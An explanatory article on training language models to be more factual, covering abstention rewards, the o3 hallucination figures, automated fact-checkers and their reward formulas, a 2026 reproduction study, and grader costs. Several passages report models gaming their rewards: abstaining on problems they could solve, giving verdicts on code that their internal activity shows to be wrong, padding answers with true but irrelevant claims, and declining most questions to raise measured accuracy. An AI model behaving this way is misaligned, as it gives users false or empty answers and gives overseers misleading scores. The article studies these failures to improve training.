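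The reward for abstaining can also be too high, as Bottman and Oblomkov found. A program that checks answers can't check whether "I don't know" is sincere, so the developer has to set a fixed reward for it. One small model answered 70% of school mathematics problems correctly, so with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for abstaining had to stay below about 0.7. If it is much higher, training can teach such a model to abstain on nearly every problem, including ones it could solve.

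In principle the model could abstain only on the hard problems, but training on one question also changes its behaviour on others. Bottman and Oblomkov saw this spillover when they trained models to find bugs. A program can confirm a bug by running an example that fails, but no test can prove that code is correct, so the training rewarded the verdict "correct" without checking it. When that reward was relatively high, models learned to call buggy code correct. When the reward for finding a bug was three times the break-even level, they called about half of the correct programs buggy. In a similar experiment with logic puzzles, a simple test of the model's internal activity could still identify the right verdict after the model had stopped giving it, so at least some of the false answers came from the reward and not from ignorance.

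### From o3 to the models of 2026

The best-known sign of such a side effect in a commercial model comes from OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3, a model trained to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a test about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. But o3 also gave more correct answers, 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI noted that o3 tends to make more claims overall and said more research was needed to explain the results.

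If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 left 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1. On SimpleQA, false answers rose less, from 44% with o1 to 51% with o3.

These figures do not prove that checkable rewards caused the increase. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning too, and did not publish how the two models' rewards differed. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the increase justified the many headlines about it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) makes the same point about causation for DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model. Both hallucinated more than selected counterparts in tests of long answers, but their data, rewards and optimisation had all changed together.

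Newer models can be highly accurate without constantly guessing. Artificial Analysis scores models on AA-Omniscience by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, with no penalty for abstaining. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 67, even though Artificial Analysis had since removed the easiest questions. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with GPT-5.5, an earlier leader in accuracy, and with OpenAI's 2025 figures. The wrong-answer figures for the two newer models are calculated from their published scores.

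| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o1, PersonQA | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3, PersonQA | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The tests differ, so only rows for the same test are roughly comparable. Fable 5.2 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.5, mostly because it knew more. When it did not know, it still guessed more often than it abstained. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 did much better on this, giving wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they failed to answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came next with 8%, but a low figure can also come from abstaining on nearly everything.

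OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it trained to reason through reinforcement learning, makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company tested both on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Such a test can overstate a new model's improvement, because it uses questions that older models are known to have got wrong. Still, together with the AA-Omniscience results, it suggests that training models to reason does not inevitably cause the increase seen in o3.

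## Can automated fact-checkers replace people for long answers?

Automated fact-checkers can replace people for most of the routine checking of long answers. They judge single claims about as reliably as ordinary human raters and take seconds instead of minutes. They have worked less well as a source of rewards, because a model can raise its score by adding true but irrelevant facts or by writing less. Researchers who developed these training methods report large gains in factual precision. However, when Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained one small model with five such methods, none produced a substantial gain (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026).

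### From an answer to a reward

An automated fact-checker splits a long answer into atomic claims and rewords them so that each makes sense alone. For example, "She moved there in 1891" becomes "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891". The checker then judges each claim against evidence, either from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or from a web search, and a formula combines the verdicts into a reward.

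Tian and colleagues used an automated version of FActScore, in which GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and a small Llama model checked them against Wikipedia. VeriScore, a later checker, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, so it would skip a remark that Curie was inspiring. It then checks each claim against web search results.

If either checker finds no evidence for a claim, it gives the same verdict whether the claim is true or false. A developer can instead penalise only claims that the evidence contradicts. This avoids penalising true claims about obscure subjects, but it also leaves invented details unpenalised if no document mentions them.

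### Preference pairs scored by software

The simplest use of a checker is to choose between answers in place of a human rater. Tian and colleagues used FActScore to measure the factual precision of several answers to the same question, treated the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one, and trained the model with direct preference optimisation.

Tian and colleagues' method raised the factual precision of biographies by Llama 2 (seven billion parameters) from 68.7% after imitation training to 88.0%, in tests on people outside the training set. Correct facts per biography rose from 13.5 to 19.3, and wrong ones fell from 6.5 to 2.8. On medical questions, precision rose from 62.7% to 80.9%. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human ratings, scored 77.4% on the biographies and 61.9% on the medical questions. That comparison favours the automated fact-checker, because Tian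 and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, while Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant. When they applied their method to Llama-2-Chat, precision rose by only about five percentage points on each task.

FActScore supplied both the reward and the test score, so the models might have learned its quirks instead of becoming more accurate. To find out, Tian and colleagues paid people to count the facts and errors in 25 answers from each model. For this check, the models were versions of the original Llama.

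| Task | Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% |
| Medical questions | People | 66.2% | 83.8% |
| Medical questions | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% |

The sample is small, but people saw large gains on both tasks. However, the training made the style worse. GPT-4 judged the trained model's text more fluent than the imitation model's in only 33% of comparisons.

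Tian and colleagues also tried a reward that needs no evidence. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by how often the most common answer appeared. On Llama 2's biographies, this raised precision to 78.3%, but the average number of correct facts fell from 13.5 to 11.7. A reward based on confidence also cannot detect a misconception that the model repeats every time.

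Lin and colleagues extended the approach to general requests with FLAME. In a pilot experiment on biographies, a version of Llama 2 was much more accurate with access to search (55.4% precision) than from memory (39.1%). But when they trained the model to prefer the search-assisted biographies to its own, its precision without search fell to 23.5%. When they instead used pairs made only from the model's own better and worse biographies, precision rose to 41.6%. Lin and colleagues attributed the drop to facts in the search-assisted biographies that the model did not know, which fits Schulman's argument about unfamiliar answers.

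FLAME first sorts requests by whether they call for facts. The model learns to imitate its own earlier answers for those that do, and answers that people wrote for the rest. The later preference stage uses two sets of answer pairs, one ranked by helpfulness and the other by an automated fact-checker. Compared with ordinary training, this cut wrong facts from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography and raised precision by 5.6 points. It did not appear to reduce helpfulness, since an AI judge preferred FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time on general requests. That figure was 40.8% for an earlier variant that used only the factual pairs.

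### Rewarding each supported claim

Preference pairs collected in advance describe the model as it was before training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, instead checked new answers as the model wrote them during reinforcement learning. The main term of their reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1}$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the number of all claims. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also gives longer answers a slight advantage when precision is equal.

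| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short answer | 8 | 10 | 0.73 |
| Longer answer, equally precise | 16 | 20 | 0.76 |
| Short answer plus ten true but irrelevant claims | 18 | 20 | 0.86 |

The irrelevant claims do more for the reward than twice as much useful information. This is true in general, because adding one supported claim changes the reward by

$$\frac{F+1}{T+2} - \frac{F}{T+1} = \frac{T+1-F}{(T+1)(T+2)}$$

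$F$ can never exceed $T$, so the change is always positive. Any true statement raises the reward, whatever the question was.

Chen and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, admitted that it had few details, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. They therefore added two terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \, \mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

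The second term rewards detail. The third gives a bonus of $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better overall than one from a reference model. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. In the main version, $\lambda$ was 0 and $\mu$ was 0.1.

A bonus of 0.1 is not always enough. In the table above, the ten irrelevant claims add 0.13 to the reward. An answer that includes them and loses the bonus still scores 0.86, while the short, relevant answer scores 0.83 with the bonus.

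Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, using several combinations of these terms. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
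| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding the model for precision and detail produced the worst answers, despite the best factual scores. Chen and colleagues found that the model had filled its answers with general statements that were true but irrelevant. Anyone judging only by precision and the number of supported claims would have chosen this version.

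Their preferred version raised precision by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%. They used VeriScore for both the reward and the test, though with different underlying language models. Because of the cost, they did not have people confirm the gain.

### All or nothing

The method in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives no partial credit. A language model compares the whole answer with web pages that the developer collected in advance. The answer earns 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Adding ten irrelevant facts to an answer that already earns 1 can't raise its score, and it creates ten more chances of an error.

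This reward has the opposite weakness, which is that it favors short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of being free of errors, and one with 20 claims has only a 36% chance. The safest answers are therefore very short ones or "I don't know". In the training objective, only the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages such answers. When the penalty coefficient was 0.001 instead of 0.003, one model learned to write brief, uninformative answers.

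With a suitable penalty, the share of false claims in long answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Its biographies went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the claims it left out were mostly false, and the number of correct ones barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after).

The same experiment tested a reward based on VeriScore. It reduced false claims almost as much, to 40.6%, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. With the all-or-nothing reward, the win rate was 53.9%. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar loss of quality when they left out their quality bonus. A third reward, a language model's rating of overall quality without a separate fact-check, raised the share of false claims to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error improved that model's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

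The table below lists the published gains. Each row has its own model, questions and checker, so their sizes are not comparable.

| Method | Model | Precision | Correct facts per answer | Judged quality |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Tian and colleagues, biographies | Llama 2, 7 billion | 68.7% → 88.0% | 13.5 → 19.3 | Less fluent (tested on Llama models) |
| FLAME, biographies | Llama 2, 70 billion | 42.3% → 47.9% | 24.6 → 25.9 | Preferred 51.2% of the time |
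| Chen and colleagues, six question sets | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | Preferred 54.4% of the time |
| All-or-nothing reward, biographies | Qwen3, 8 billion | 23.8% → 54.2% | 8.8 → 8.6 | Win rate 54.7% → 53.9% |

### The October 2026 reproduction

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods, first in their original settings and then on a common model. The five were FLAME, Chen and colleagues' method, FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH. FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. KnowRL and FAITH use rewards designed for short questions with a known answer. Amatya and colleagues did not include the all-or-nothing reward.

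Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of the published results in the original settings. FLAME still made Llama 2's biographies more accurate than ordinary training did, but by 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6, and a judge preferred its answers 37.7% of the time instead of 51.2%. FactAlign's published model had higher precision than the model it started from, 73.0% compared with 67.5%. But when they used the method to train a smaller model, without some of the original data, its score fell.

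KnowRL's published accuracy gain is real but misleading. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its released model scored 5.7%, up from 2.0% before training, much as KnowRL reported. But this measure excludes questions the model declines to answer. After training, the model declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

For the common test, Amatya and colleagues applied each method to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and scored the results with VeriScore. They also had a language model remove claims irrelevant to the request. In the table, "Original" is the standard Llama 3.1 before any of this training.

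| Version of Llama 3.1 | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

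FAITH has the highest precision because its biographies averaged only three words, compared with 274 from the original model. The only other significant gain was for Chen and colleagues' method, whose score for precision and number of relevant facts combined rose from 0.325 to 0.342. That score gives full credit for quantity at 20 claims, and the gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised the threshold to 23.

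They traced the poor results to rewards that favour length, format or brevity. Chen and colleagues' reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims in an answer. For example, one model responded that it had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then described what garden designers do, and received a factual reward of 0.93. FLAME's reward, measured per thousand words, was higher for the original model's answers than for FLAME's own. Chen and colleagues' reward was higher for their own model's answers, but only because the other models did not use the format it requires.

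Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The original model already added about 1.4 supported but irrelevant facts per biography, and after training with Chen and colleagues' reward it added 1.1. On general requests, the number rose slightly, from 4.0 to 4.4. So the reward can be gamed, but this short training run did not clearly teach the model to do so. Chen and colleagues' own experiments, where the win rate fell to 36.9%, are better evidence that models learn to game it. FAITH's three-word biographies also have a simpler cause than its reward, because the model was already that brief after its imitation stage, which used short answers as examples.

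The training budgets were small too. Amatya and colleagues trained Chen and colleagues' method for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number. On the common model, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and ran each method once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Larger models or longer runs might do better.

The short reinforcement learning run does not explain the whole difference, because Chen and colleagues reported a gain before reinforcement learning began. Imitation training alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. Amatya and colleagues used the same 3,000 training examples, but precision barely changed, from 35.1% to 35.3%. LoRA may be part of the reason. The tests also differed, as the same model's starting scores of 25.9% and 35.1% show.

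Amatya and colleagues wrote to the developers of all five methods about discrepancies between their papers and released materials. Only FAITH's developers had replied by publication. They supplied some missing data and confirmed that they had lost one of the configuration files.

The results suggest that rewards from automated fact-checkers can raise measured precision when a developer trains for long enough, since two separate groups got that result with VeriScore. The results don't yet give a small team a method it can expect to work on a new model.

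### How often the checker is right

A reward can fail because its formula is bad or because the fact-checker's verdicts are wrong. To test the verdicts, two of the researchers behind the reproduction labelled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. VeriScore's labels matched their consensus on 84% of claims, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 78%.

Those two percentages make the software look better than it was. The consensus covers only the 203 claims on which both annotators agreed, and these were probably the easier ones. VeriScore matched one annotator on 80% of claims and the other on 75%, about as often as the annotators matched each other.

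Among the claims with a human consensus, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. (The sample contained roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so these are not rates for ordinary text.) A developer can usually trust its approvals, but a rejected claim may well have support that the checker failed to find. A model trained on such verdicts may stop mentioning true facts that are hard to find online.

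The choice of evidence changed the scores more than any training method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote at length. The ranking also changed, with the model trained using Chen and colleagues' method moving from slightly below the original model to significantly above it. Even the first step, extracting claims, is unstable. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answer produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

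People do not necessarily judge long answers better than automated fact-checkers do. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a model write two long factual answers to each question, then inserted errors into one of them, so the correct choice was known in advance. Three non-expert annotators were asked to pick the better answer. They called 18% of the pairs a tie and, when they made a choice, were right 76.8% of the time on average. Settling the ties by coin toss lowers their accuracy to about 72%.

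GPT-4o chose the better answer 63% of the time when simply asked, and 81% with a fact-checking tool that searched the web. But with a more detailed prompt that had it write its own answer first, it reached 78% without search, and adding the tool raised that only to 80%. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the model compare the answers more carefully.

The lead of three or four points over people is modest, and it was measured on planted errors, which may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. But it agrees with the Google DeepMind study, in which an automated checker beat the majority vote of human raters on single sentences.

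### Speed and price

Speed was the first obstacle to using these checkers during training. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by sending out all of an answer's claims and searches at once. A human checker needs about nine minutes for a short biography.

Checking at that speed took 32 H100 graphics processors (GPUs). Another 40 trained and ran the model, so checking used 44% of the GPUs.

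Checking a typical answer would cost about 17 cents if a GPU costs $3 an hour and a web search costs a tenth of a cent. Five seconds on 32 GPUs would cost 13 cents, and 40 searches, one for each claim, would cost 4 cents. This estimate is probably too high, since the system can work on several answers at the same time.

| Checking the 512,000 answers in the earlier illustration | Cost per answer | Total |
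|---|---:|---:|
| People | $4.00 | $2,048,000 |
| Automated fact-checker | $0.17 | about $89,000 |
| Reward model trained on 20,000 human-checked answers | – | $80,000 plus computing |

The automated checker costs about as much as a reward model trained on human ratings, but it looks up evidence for every answer. The all-or-nothing method costs less. It checks the whole answer in one pass instead of claim by claim and takes its evidence from stored pages, which made it two to four times as fast as VeriScore on eight GPUs.

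### Automated graders at AI companies

AI companies also use language models to grade their own products. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes graders that judge whether an answer is unsafe under the company's policies. Aigazine reports that the GPT-5.2 system card includes factual accuracy results from an AI grader with web access, which checked answers to thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

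| Model | False claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

These are test results, and they do not show whether OpenAI also trains its models on the grader's verdicts.

Error rates this low are hard for any grader to measure. Suppose 1% of a model's claims are false, and the grader catches 90% of them but also rejects 1% of the true ones. It will report an error rate of 1.9%, and more than half of the claims it rejects will be true. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates, because the same grader probably makes similar mistakes on each model. But a model that mentions more obscure facts could still look worse only because the grader fails to find them.

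Outsiders need to know how a company ran such a test before they can judge the result. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card for GPT-6 Astra does not always explain its evaluations properly.

Checking a grader against people would not cost a large company much. If 1% of claims are false, a random sample of 300 would contain only about three errors, too few to learn anything from, while a sample of 10,000 would contain about 100. Having one person check each of those 10,000 claims would cost $1,200 at the 12 cents per claim that Min and colleagues paid, or perhaps several times that if the checkers had to search the whole web.
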